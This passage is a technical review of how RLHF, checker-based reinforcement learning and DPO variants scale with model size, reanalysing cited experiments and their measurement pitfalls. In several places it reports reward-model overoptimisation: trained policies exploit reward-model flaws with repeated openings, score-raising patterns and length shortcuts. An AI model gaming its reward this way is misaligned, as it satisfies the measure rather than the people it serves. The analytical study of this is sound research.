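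It is less certain that readers would agree about which policies were better. A larger judge from outside the experiment preferred the stories from the direct-answer group in only 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. In one of the runs, 94% of the stories that the policy wrote at its peak gold rating began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues point out that a high gold rating can coexist with this kind of repetition. The gold model compared stories in pairs and could not penalise a policy for writing the same opening every time. Gao and colleagues note a corresponding limit of their own experiment, which measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not between the gold model and what people want.

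## Whether larger models gain less from reinforcement learning

A larger reward model usually trains a better policy, but a larger policy may gain less from the same reward model. Two studies of RLHF found this, and one calls the result "inverse scaling". Studies that replaced the reward model with a checker found that larger models learned more from each problem. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team measured improvement, but the source of the reward also seems to matter.

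### Larger policies against a fixed reward model

Gao and colleagues used a 1.2B policy in most of their experiments on overoptimisation but also tried a 6B policy. They trained both against the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model and repeated the comparison with a 3B proxy. The 6B policy wrote better answers overall, but its gold score rose less from start to peak. The difference was clearest with best-of-n sampling.

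The 6B policy gained less, but it did not overoptimise more. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. One might have expected the more capable policy to find the flaws in the reward model sooner.

A larger policy can gain less even when nothing has gone wrong, because best-of-n only selects among answers the policy already writes. The possible gain therefore depends on how much those answers vary in quality. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 answers is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a perfect reward model, a policy whose answers have a standard deviation of 1 point could gain about 2.5 points, and one with a standard deviation of 0.8 could gain only about 2. If larger policies write fewer bad answers, their answers may well vary less.

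Raychev and colleagues' result on overoptimisation is less reassuring. They trained policies of 0.6B to 8B parameters to write stories, using a fixed judge. When the judge named the better story without reasoning first, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. When the judge reasoned first, the 8B policy still had the highest peak, but its rating began to fall after about 130 training steps, compared with about 320 for the 4B policy. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, because each step may move a larger policy further in KL. But a developer who stopped both runs at step 320 would evaluate the 8B policy well after its peak, and could wrongly conclude that it had little to gain from reinforcement learning.

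Hou and colleagues covered a much wider range of sizes, training policies of 9B to 200B parameters with a fixed 32B reward model. They averaged the gains on MATH, LiveCodeBench (a coding test) and GPQA. The average gain fell from 4.4 percentage points for the 9B policy to 1.9 for the 200B policy.

### Possible reasons for the smaller gain

A ceiling effect is the most obvious explanation, since a model that starts with a high score has less room to improve. The 9B policy averaged 32.3% on the three tests before reinforcement learning, so its gain removed about 6.5% of its errors. We can't calculate the same figure for the larger policies because Hou and colleagues don't give their starting scores. But the 200B policy gained 1.9 points, which would be 6.5% of its errors only if it had started at about 71%. That seems too high for a model from 2024, when GPQA and LiveCodeBench were hard even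 for the best systems. If it started at 50%, it removed 3.8% of its errors. A ceiling effect therefore probably explains some but not all of the decline.

The mismatch in size between a 32B reward model and a 200B policy cannot fully explain the smaller gain. The 32B model may be unable to score the larger policy's responses accurately, but the gain also shrank with policy size when Hou and colleagues used a 200B reward model.

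The team's method of normalizing rewards may have made training worse for strong policies. For each prompt, they subtracted the average reward of the policy's answers and divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a policy gets four answers right and the reward model gives them 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, where the differences are only noise. After normalization, the four rewards are the same as if the scores had been −1, 0, 1 and 2. A policy whose answers are usually all right, or all equally good, would therefore learn a lot of noise. This is conjecture, but it fits the team's suspicion that inaccurate rewards add noise to training.

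Hou and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best of several answers from the 9B policy, without any further training. This raised scores considerably more than training the policy on the same number of answers per prompt. The reward model could evidently identify better answers than the policy learned to produce, so the training method was also limiting the policy's gains. Hou and colleagues used one training strategy for all policy sizes, and it may have suited the smaller ones better.

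Finally, all three tests measure reasoning, so they show little about whether a 200B model becomes more helpful or refuses harmful requests more reliably after RLHF. Gao and colleagues' gold model is closer to what people usually mean by alignment, because it learned from human preferences, but they compared only two policy sizes. Neither study supports a claim as broad as "RLHF works worse at scale."

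### Maths training with a checker

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, removed the reward model altogether. They trained Qwen2.5 models on about 50,000 maths problems, and a script rewarded each answer only if it was correct. They ran the experiments on both base and instruction-tuned models, three times for each setting. Their test loss is simply the share of 500 held-out problems that the model got wrong, and it followed a power law:

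log(test loss) = −k(N) × log(D) + E(N)

Here D is the number of distinct training problems, N is the model's parameter count, and E(N) sets the starting level. The slope k(N) is the scaling exponent and measures learning efficiency. The table gives the published slopes for models with up to 14B parameters and what they imply.

| Model size | Slope, base | Errors removed by 10× data | Slope, instruction-tuned | Errors removed by 10× data |
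|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.0070 | 1.6% | 0.0054 | 1.2% |
| 1.5B | 0.0268 | 6.0% | 0.0065 | 1.5% |
| 3B | 0.0181 | 4.1% | 0.0164 | 3.7% |
| 7B | 0.0409 | 9.0% | 0.0469 | 10.2% |
| 14B | 0.0739 | 15.6% | 0.0504 | 11.0% |

Larger models generally had steeper slopes, so training on the same problems removed a larger share of their errors. Among the base models, the 14B model would have gained more points than the 0.5B model unless its error rate was already less than about a tenth of the smaller model's. The same law fitted test loss against training compute, with a slope of 0.0075 for the 0.5B base model and 0.068 for the 14B. At any amount of compute in the range tested, the larger model did better, even though it could process far fewer problems.

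Tan and colleagues suspected that this trend would not last, because larger models start with fewer errors and the remaining ones are harder to remove. A later version of their study extended the experiments to 72B models. Larger models were still more efficient, but the slope k(N) showed signs of leveling off as the models grew. There is already a hint of this in the table, where doubling the size of the instruction-tuned model from 7B to 14B raised the slope by only 7%.

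This levelling off makes the results easier to reconcile with those of Hou and colleagues, who measured gains in points. For the two instruction-tuned models, ten times the data removes 10.2% of the 7B model's errors and 11.0% of the 14B model's. If the 14B model's initial error rate was more than 7% below the 7B model's, which is likely, it would gain fewer points despite removing a slightly larger share of its errors. Whether larger models appear to gain less or learn more efficiently could therefore depend on the measure used. Hou and colleagues also started from fine-tuned policies, the smallest of which was 9B, so they tested a range in which the rise in efficiency was already slowing.

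### Why very small models learned so little

Tan and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. If every answer in the group is right, or every answer is wrong, there is no difference to learn from. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both outcomes is

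1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With 16 answers to a problem, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 15% if the model solves the problem 1% of the time, 81% if it solves it 10% of the time, and 15% again at 99%. A model therefore learns most from problems that it sometimes solves. The training problems had been filtered for difficulty, so a 0.5B model may have failed many of them every time. With easy problems, the 14B model might have had little to learn, and the trend across sizes could have reversed.

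In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from a 14B Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning on maths, then grouped the answers by solution strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the untrained model's 16 answers. The untrained model may have been able to use some of those strategies, but too rarely for them to appear in such a small sample. If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use its better strategies more often, a larger model might gain more because it has more good strategies, but it would gain less if it already used them most of the time.

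### Ceilings and speed

A power law cannot describe a whole training run, because it has no limit on accuracy other than 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems solved after an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the share solved at the start. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how steeply performance rises. B is about 2 for the team's best recipe. At B = 2, the model has made half of its eventual gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute and 90% at three times.

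Khatri and colleagues treat separately how high a model's performance can get and how fast it gets there, which a single gain figure combines. Most of their experiments used an 8B dense model, but they also trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters and 16 experts. Scout had a much higher ceiling and passed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This is strong evidence that the larger model reached a higher level, but not that it gained more, since it presumably also started higher. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, and the researchers leave a scaling law that includes model size to future work.

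Their results give another reason for caution when comparing model sizes under one recipe. In one set-up, calculating the last layer of the 8B model with higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger policy that gains little may therefore have reached the limit of its recipe rather than its own limit.

Comparisons between models also depend on when researchers measure the gains. According to Cheng and colleagues, the plateau usually appears only late in training, and on maths a fitted curve predicts reliably only up to about twice the compute used to fit it. A straight line on logarithmic axes can fit the middle of a run well, which may be why Tan and colleagues could use one. If training stops when two models are at different points on their curves, the difference in their gains is weak evidence about where each would plateau.

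With a fixed compute budget, the policy's size also affects how much training is possible. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B, 3B and 7B trained with LoRA on maths. At equal compute, larger policies generated fewer answers and had fewer updates, and the best way to divide compute between generating answers and learning from them changed with model size. The finding that the larger model is always the better use of compute assumes a particular division, so it may not hold for others.

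### What changes when a checker replaces the reward model

A checker gives every correct answer the same reward, so normalisation has no small, noisy differences between correct answers to magnify. Strong policies more often get all their answers to a problem right, so they may benefit most from a checker.

The best direct comparison comes from ByteDance. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 25B policy on many kinds of tasks at once, using different sources of reward:

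| Source of reward | How test scores developed |
|---|---|
| Checkers, such as running the code | Rose throughout training |
| Reward model that sees the correct answer | Rose until about step 2,800 |
| Reward model without a correct answer to compare with | Rose until about step 2,100, then fell |

Every task used the same policy, so model size cannot explain the pattern. The tasks did differ, because creative writing has no correct answer to check. Even so, one would expect this order if unreliable rewards limit how long training keeps helping. Training policies of several sizes on the same tasks, once with a checker and once with a reward model, would show how much of the disagreement between Hou and colleagues and Tan and colleagues comes from the reward.

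Checkers also take little compute to run. In Wilhelm and Kao's experiments with a 3B policy, the best runs with rule-based rewards used about 72% of their compute to update the policy. With a 7B reward model that scored each step of a solution, that share fell to about 44%, partly because the reward model also used compute. These shares maximised the reward during training but did not reliably give the best test results. On two maths benchmarks with 500 problems in total, the best run for each type of reward scored between 69.8% and 71.4%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

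Checkers cover only tasks with checkable answers, and improvement on these may not carry over to other tasks. Tan and colleagues' 14B base model improved on maths tests, from school problems to competition questions, but it improved only marginally on coding and science and got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14B Qwen3 model and a 12B Gemma 3 model on the same maths problems, and the two models' scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. If models of nearly the same size can respond so differently outside maths, a law for maths accuracy is a poor guide to how a model's behaviour will change with size.

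### Whether more prompts help

Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts for their policies and tested performance during training. Scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench rose quickly at first and then nearly levelled off. The reward kept rising steadily, so the policy was still learning to satisfy the reward model after it had almost stopped improving on the tests. However, the number of prompts and the number of updates grew together, so it is unclear from the plateau alone which of the two had stopped helping.

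Shen and colleagues added 5 million new prompts to an original set of 1 million, but the 25B policy's overall test score was 37.7, the same as with the original set alone. Performance peaked at around 3,500 steps and then declined.

To find out why, the researchers looked at the rewards. Their reward model compared each answer with a reference, which was the correct solution for reasoning tasks and the best of several answers from the SFT model for other tasks. A score above 0.5 meant the reward model rated the policy's answer above the reference. About 90% of the new prompts had scores above 0.5, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that many high-scoring ones were worse than the reference. These answers contained patterns that raised the score without improving the answer, and the problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

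The team then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, because it considered them harder and less open to exploitation. Adding them to the original set let the policy keep improving between steps 2,000 and 4,000, when it had previously levelled off. Using 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead made the results worse. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that good prompts are scarce. But the method selects prompts from the lowest score upwards, so a larger share also includes prompts on which the reward model is easier to fool. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adding more prompts of the same quality would make the results worse.

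Better prompts seemed to help a larger policy at least as much as a smaller one, even though the researchers chose them using the smaller policy's scores. The full recipe combined this prompt selection with an early focus on coding and maths. Compared with ordinary RLHF on the original prompts, it raised the score on the harder of two test sets from 23.9 to 25.1 for the 25B policy and from 34.0 to 35.4 for a 150B policy. These differences measure the benefit of a better recipe, not the whole gain from RLHF, but they give no sign that larger models respond less.

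Tan and colleagues tested the effect of the number of distinct prompts more directly by keeping the total amount of training fixed. They divided their maths problems into smaller sets with the same mix of difficulties and trained 7B models on each set several times over. Performance hardly changed when the models saw each problem up to 25 times. At that rate, 2,000 distinct problems repeated 25 times would work about as well as 50,000 problems seen once. Performance began to fall with more repetition, and the models clearly overfitted at 100 passes. Khatri and colleagues also reused problems, going through about 52,000 of them many times in their long runs.

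Gao and colleagues found that repeating the same comparisons did almost nothing for their reward models. A reward model sees the same two answers and the same label each time, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy writes new answers whenever a prompt is repeated and gets new rewards for them. The policy has also changed in the meantime, so it can make new mistakes and learn from them.

The three results on prompts are consistent if an unreliable reward usually limits gains more than a shortage of prompts does. Extra training with a checker keeps helping for a long time, even on problems the model has already seen, whereas extra training with a reward model eventually teaches the model to exploit the reward model's errors. New prompts don't prevent this, and they can speed it up if the reward model judges them badly, as seems to have happened at ByteDance.

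Extra answers to each prompt also have diminishing returns. Hou and colleagues got most of the benefit from going from one answer to four. Going from 4 to 16 raised the 9B policy's average on five benchmarks by only 0.7 points when the reward model was 9B, and by 0.1 when it was 32B. On AlignBench, the test of general preferences, 16 answers gave significantly worse results. The method with a checker could again make use of more data. Tan and colleagues found that up to 32 answers per problem kept improving what their 7B models learned from each problem, although smaller groups made better use of a small compute budget.

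Tan and colleagues tested their models on problems from the same source as the training set, so it would be risky to conclude that 2,000 prompts are enough for alignment. Good behaviour in unforeseen situations probably takes a wider variety of prompts.

The right prompts may also depend on model size. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem that the model had learned to solve at least 90% of the time, and this raised the ceiling on performance. A larger model would solve more of the same problems that reliably from the start, so it may need harder prompts more than additional ones.

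## Direct preference optimisation at different model sizes

Researchers can change the sizes of the policy and the reward model separately in RLHF, but not in direct preference optimisation (DPO), where the policy also acts as its own reward model. Comparisons between DPO models of different sizes are also unusually sensitive to training settings, which researchers often copy from one size to another.

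### What the loss asks for

For one preference pair, the DPO loss is −log σ(h), where the margin h is β times the difference between two logarithms: log(π/π_ref) for the preferred answer minus log(π/π_ref) for the rejected answer. Each logarithm measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. With a smaller β, the policy must move further from the starting model to produce the same margin.

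Before training, both logarithms are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred answer 150 times more likely and the rejected one 150 times less likely. With the common setting β = 0.1, the margin is then about 1 and the loss is 0.31. Over an answer of 100 tokens, a factor of 150 amounts to a change of about 5% per token.

The strength of each update is proportional to β × σ(−h), which falls from 0.5β to 0.27β in this example. It keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so widening the margin always lowers the loss. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) compares DPO with IPO, a variant whose squared loss is lowest at a fixed margin. In an 8B Qwen3 model, the gap in log-probability between the two answers reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps of DPO but stayed near the predicted value of 5 under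 IPO. Six other models of 4B to 7B parameters showed the same contrast.

Mislabelled pairs limit DPO's margin because the loss on each wrong label is large when the policy is very confident. When Xu and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, the final margin fell from 1,041 to 97. Perfectly consistent labels, such as those from a program that checks answers, remove this limit.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even while both answers become less likely. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the dataset. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example with three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one ranking the first answer above the second and the other the reverse. A policy that splits its probability equally between these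 two answers minimises the loss, but so does one that puts practically all of its probability on the third answer, about which the data contain no information.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether this freedom causes problems in language models. They trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third variant called SLiC. For each size and method they tried seven values of β, which produced a range of KL divergences from the starting model. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

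As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell, much as it does when a policy exploits a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, although a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well.

With the same β, the 1B model moved much further from its starting point than the larger models, so a constant β does not keep the KL divergence constant across model sizes. The 1B model also reached a lower win rate and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. Some of the 1B model's disadvantage may come from a KL constraint that was too loose for it.

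In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models withstood more optimisation, while a larger policy overoptimised at about the same KL divergence as a smaller one. If the same holds for DPO, larger models probably resist overoptimisation because they score responses more accurately rather than because they generate better ones. DPO uses one model for both roles, so the two effects can't be tested separately.

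To test how far the models relied on answer length, the team fitted a linear regression to new summaries from each model, predicting DPO's implicit reward, the logarithm of π/π_ref, from length alone. Length explained much more of the variation in reward for the 1B model than for the 2.8B and 6.9B models. It also explained more at every size when the KL constraint was tight. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, learns the simplest feature that separates preferred from rejected answers, which in many human preference datasets is length. However, penalising length did not fix the problem in the 2.8B model, so length can't be the only shortcut.

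Among models of one size, neither the loss nor the accuracy at ranking pairs showed a clear relationship with the win rate. At 6.9B, runs with loose constraints often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, so a developer who watched only the loss and trained to the end of the pass would often have released a worse model. These results cover three fairly small models and mostly one task, although similar trends appeared in a 2B Gemma model and on Anthropic's dialogue data.

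### Eight algorithms at four sizes

DPO has many variants, and their developers have usually tested them on different models and data. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared eight post-training algorithms in one code base, using Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. The whole study took about 240 training runs. Li trained the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and mainly measured accuracy on its 1,319 test problems.

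The comparison covered SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and three versions of GRPO. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. SimPO drops the starting model from the loss, scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, and requires the preferred answer to score higher by a set amount. The table leaves out two of the GRPO versions, one of which failed almost completely.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
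|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| Best GRPO version | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

Of the five offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset, SimPO was the worst at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7B. SFT was the best offline method at 1.5B, where it gained 23.2 points, and the worst at 7B, where it gained 0.6. The best GRPO version beat every offline method at 1.5B but not at 0.5B. Li did not run it at the larger sizes because each run needed two GPUs.

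DPO's gain also shrank, from 17.9 points at 1.5B to 8.0 at 7B, but the 7B model had far fewer errors to remove. DPO removed 26% of the 1.5B model's errors and 33% of the 7B model's, so by this measure it worked slightly better in the larger model. By the same measure, SFT worked much worse in the larger model, removing 34% of errors at 1.5B and 2.5% at 7B.

Li concludes that the best algorithm depends on model size. Several features of the experiment weaken this conclusion, although the table seems to support it strongly.

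### How much of the reversal is formatting

The odd results at 3B come from the scoring. Strict matching counts an answer only if the model writes it in the required form, while flexible matching looks for it elsewhere in the text. Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7% under strict matching and 62.9% under flexible matching, so it could solve most of the problems but rarely wrote the answers in the required form.

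Li also scored most of the trained models by flexible matching. The 1.5B and 3B figures come from earlier runs than those in the previous table.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.6% | 44.3% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.8% | 42.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 43.1% | 40.6% | 81.0% |

At 3B, SFT and DPO improved the strict score but lowered the flexible one by about 20 points, so whether training helped this model depends on the scoring rule. DPO's 68-point rise from 3B to 7B, under strict matching with LoRA, is also partly an artefact. Under flexible matching the rise is 42 points, and it starts from a DPO-trained 3B model that scored 20 points less than the untrained one.

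SimPO's lead at 7B also disappears under flexible matching, where it scores four points below DPO and barely above SFT. Flexible matching can also misgrade answers, because it can pick up the wrong number when a model keeps writing after its answer. This may be why SimPO's flexible score is lower than its strict one. Because the ranking changes with the scoring rule, it is poor evidence that one algorithm teaches mathematics better than another.

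There is better evidence that DPO improves relative to SFT as model size increases. Under flexible matching, DPO scored 5.8 points below SFT at 1.5B, 1.4 below at 3B and 4.7 above at 7B. The trend is real in these runs, but the algorithm may not be the cause. SFT used GSM8K's reference solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of answers the model had generated. A 7B model that already solves three-quarters of the problems may have little to learn from imitating short reference solutions.

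Li started from Qwen's Instruct models, which had already been post-trained to follow instructions. The gains therefore come from a second round of post-training, and the first round may have left less room for improvement at some sizes than at others. Li reasonably chose these models because most practitioners start from them, but the results can't show how base models of different sizes respond to alignment.

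All the 7B runs used LoRA, while the main runs at smaller sizes adjusted every weight. To check whether this mattered, Li repeated three methods at 3B with LoRA and found nearly the same scores. These were strict scores between 7% and 18%, which mostly reflect formatting, and Li had no full fine-tuning run at 7B for comparison. Li also used the same learning rate, 10^−6, for LoRA and full fine-tuning, while Xu and colleagues used one 20 times higher for LoRA on 8B models. SFT may have gained so little at 7B partly because it hardly changed the model.

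Random variation could also explain SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7B, even under strict matching. A software bug initially made runs with different random seeds process the data in the same order, so repeated runs gave identical results. Li fixed the bug and repeated the 1.5B runs and some of the 3B runs. Two corrected DPO runs at 3B scored 16.5% and 12.4%. The 7B results predate the fix and amount to one run per method.

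Other work gives some support for SimPO at this size. Xu and colleagues trained three models of 8B to 9B parameters on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested their instruction following with IFEval. SimPO beat DPO by 1.4, 0.3 and 2.0 points. The study included no smaller models, so its results can't confirm a reversal.

Li also compared plain DPO with 19 alternative loss functions at 1.5B, with five runs each. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no alternative was significantly better than plain DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. This is a good reason not to choose a variant because of a small published advantage, but it doesn't show that the variants are equivalent. The best one, ORPO, scored 4.1 points more than DPO, and even that difference wasn't significant after the correction, so the test could easily fail to detect a real difference of a few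 points. And if rankings do change with size, results at 1.5B are a poor guide to which variant works best at 7B.

Finally, the choice of algorithm mattered only on the task used for training. At 1.5B parameters, scores for five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 on MATH, a set of harder problems. Five offline methods and GRPO differed by 0.47 points on three general reasoning tests. Li used alignment algorithms to teach school mathematics and did not measure helpfulness or refusals, so it would be a stretch to infer from the study which algorithm best aligns a model of a given size.

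### Why one setting for every size misleads

Li used the same learning rate, β and SimPO target at every size. Settings that suit a 7B model may be bad for a 1B model, in which case the comparison measures how well the settings fit each model as well as the effect of size.

SimPO's settings, β = 0.1 and a target of 0.5, illustrate the problem. A preferred answer meets the target only if its average log-probability per token is 5 nats higher than the rejected answer's, so its tokens must typically be about 150 times as likely. Hardly any pair of fluent answers could differ that much, so the loss pushes their probabilities apart almost as hard at the end of training as at the start. This may harm larger models less, but a small model trained with settings that required a smaller gap might have done much better than the table suggests.

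In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended their experiments from 7B and 8B models to SmolLM2 models of 135M, 360M and 1.7B. For every algorithm they tried, the best settings could be very different at the larger and smaller sizes, so they retuned all the baselines.

The paper's own method, RDPO, adds a rating to each pair that indicates how much better the preferred answer is. A parameter, β₁, controls how heavily the method relies on these ratings, with smaller values meaning heavier reliance. On a 7B model, the best of five values, 0.1, gave a 23.4% win rate on AlpacaEval. A value of 0.01 gave 16.0%, barely above the model's 15.1% before this training. On the 1.7B SmolLM2 model, however, the best value was 0.005. A developer who used that value on a 7B model might conclude that the method does almost nothing at that size.

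Viano and colleagues suggest that model size affects how heavily training should rely on the ratings, and note that their theory does not explain why. Size may not be the only reason, because the SmolLM2 models were base models, while the 7B model had already gone through SFT and comes from a different family. The different starting points also make the gains hard to compare. RDPO won more than 90% of comparisons against each SmolLM2 base model, which is less impressive if that model could not yet answer like an assistant.

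The algorithms' ranking changed with model size even after retuning. RDPO came third at 135M, roughly tied with two others at 360M and won clearly at 1.7B. Rankings can therefore depend on size for reasons other than poor settings. However, Viano and colleagues compared each algorithm at its best epoch, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate.

Tuning each model size separately, on data kept apart from the final test, makes the comparison fairer. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) uses this approach to study preference data for a 1B model, sweeping both β and the learning rate and choosing their values on a separate set of benchmarks. This requires many more runs, which is a particular burden at the largest sizes.

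### How many pairs DPO needs

No established law predicts DPO's results from model size and the number of preference pairs together. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, lists the effects of both factors as open problems. The limited evidence on the number of pairs comes mostly from models with about 8 billion parameters.

Xu and colleagues trained an 8B Qwen3 model with LoRA on different numbers of MATH problems.

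| Method | 100 examples | 500 examples | 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44% | 61% | 72% |
| DPO | 67–71% | 74% | 78% |
| GRPO | 49% | 70% | 48% |

With 100 examples, DPO did almost as well as SFT did with 7,500. Increasing the data from 100 to 7,500 examples added only 7 to 11 points for DPO, compared with 28 for SFT.

These percentages may measure preference accuracy rather than the ability to solve problems. The team describes its held-out test as preference accuracy on 100 problems, meaning how often the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than an incorrect one. Guessing would score 50%. If the table uses this measure, DPO has an advantage because its loss trains this comparison directly. With 100 problems, the standard error is also 4 to 5 points, so the rise from 74% to 78% could be noise. GRPO's collapse at 7,500 examples conflicts with the steady improvement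 that Tan and colleagues found with the same algorithm. Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to groups of answers that were all correct or all incorrect.

The early flattening of DPO is compatible with the summarisation results, in which some models peaked a quarter of the way through the data. But in both cases, the amount of training also changed with the number of pairs. A developer might benefit more from a large dataset by raising β or lowering the learning rate, so that the policy takes longer to reach the KL divergence beyond which it stops improving.

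### More samples, worse pairs

Developers often make preference pairs without human labellers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the pair. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that going from 5 to 200 answers per prompt did not consistently improve Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B, although a larger sample should contain better and worse examples. They tested two versions of each model, one they had fine-tuned themselves and one its developer had released as an assistant. The released Llama model had a lower win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with 200 answers per prompt than with 5.

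To find out whether the preferred or the rejected answer was responsible, the team picked seven of the 200 answers to each prompt: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates for the models trained with the best answer as the preferred one.

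| Starting model | Worst answer rejected | Answer two standard deviations below the mean rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned by the team | 16.8% | 19.1% |
| Llama, released assistant | 43.1% | 48.1% |
| Mistral, fine-tuned by the team | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Mistral, released assistant | 33.5% | 34.2% |

Rejecting a moderately bad answer worked better than rejecting the worst one in all four cases. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of 5 answers is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 200 is 2.7 below. The worst of 200 may fail in an obvious way that the model rarely repeats. Once the model can distinguish it from the preferred answer, σ(−h) is small and further training on the pair changes the model little. This explanation is consistent with the training loss, which fell lowest for the best-and-worst pairs even though they did not produce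 the best models.

Pairs that were too similar did even worse. Training the released Llama model to prefer answers two standard deviations above the mean over answers one standard deviation above it gave a win rate of only 34.6%. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend pairing the best of all the sampled answers, as the preferred answer, with the worst of only five, as the rejected one. With this rule, sampling more answers did improve the results. The optimum of two standard deviations may differ in larger or smaller models, whose answers vary in quality by different amounts.

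### Rejected answers from smaller models

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, found that mistakes from smaller models usually work better as rejected answers in DPO than the student's own. Another common recipe pairs the student's own answer, as the rejected one, with a stronger model's, on the theory that a model learns most from its own mistakes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 students of 7B to 72B on correct GPT-4o programs, then trained them with DPO on 24,248 further programming problems. The preferred answer was always a correct GPT-4o program, and the rejected one always failed at least one test. Within each student size, only the source of the rejected programs changed.

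The table gives the average success rate over four sampled answers to each of 5,000 new problems. The students' own wrong answers were generated before their SFT.

| Student | After SFT | More SFT, no DPO | DPO, student's own wrong answers | DPO, wrong answers from a 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6% | 56.3% | 54.6% | 58.5% |
| 14B | 60.2% | 60.9% | 59.6% | 62.5% |
| 32B | 62.9% | 64.5% | 63.9% | 65.1% |
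| 72B | 65.2% | 65.0% | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The 7B and 14B students did worse after DPO on their own mistakes than with no DPO. Mistakes they made after SFT were more harmful, lowering the 7B student's score to 52.7%. In all 18 pairings of a student with a smaller Qwen model, DPO on the smaller model's mistakes worked better than DPO on either set of the student's own. Generating the rejected programs for the 72B student with the 0.5B model also took less than 1% of the compute needed to generate them with the 72B student itself.

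In the last column, all four students learned from the same pairs with the same settings, which makes this one of the cleaner tests of how model size affects DPO. DPO raised their scores by 2.9, 2.3, 2.2 and 2.1 points, or about 6% to 7% of the remaining errors at every size. On this task, a tenfold increase in parameters made DPO neither clearly more nor clearly less effective, although extra SFT on the preferred programs alone would have produced some of the gain.

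Cai and colleagues think the student's own mistakes are too close to what it already does well. A nearly correct program shares most of its code with a correct one, so lowering its probability can also lower that of the correct parts. To test this, they generated eight wrong programs per problem from one source and selected either those less likely under the 14B student or those more likely, matching the two sets for length and share of tests passed. With a 1.5B source, the less likely programs led to a score of 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for the more likely ones.

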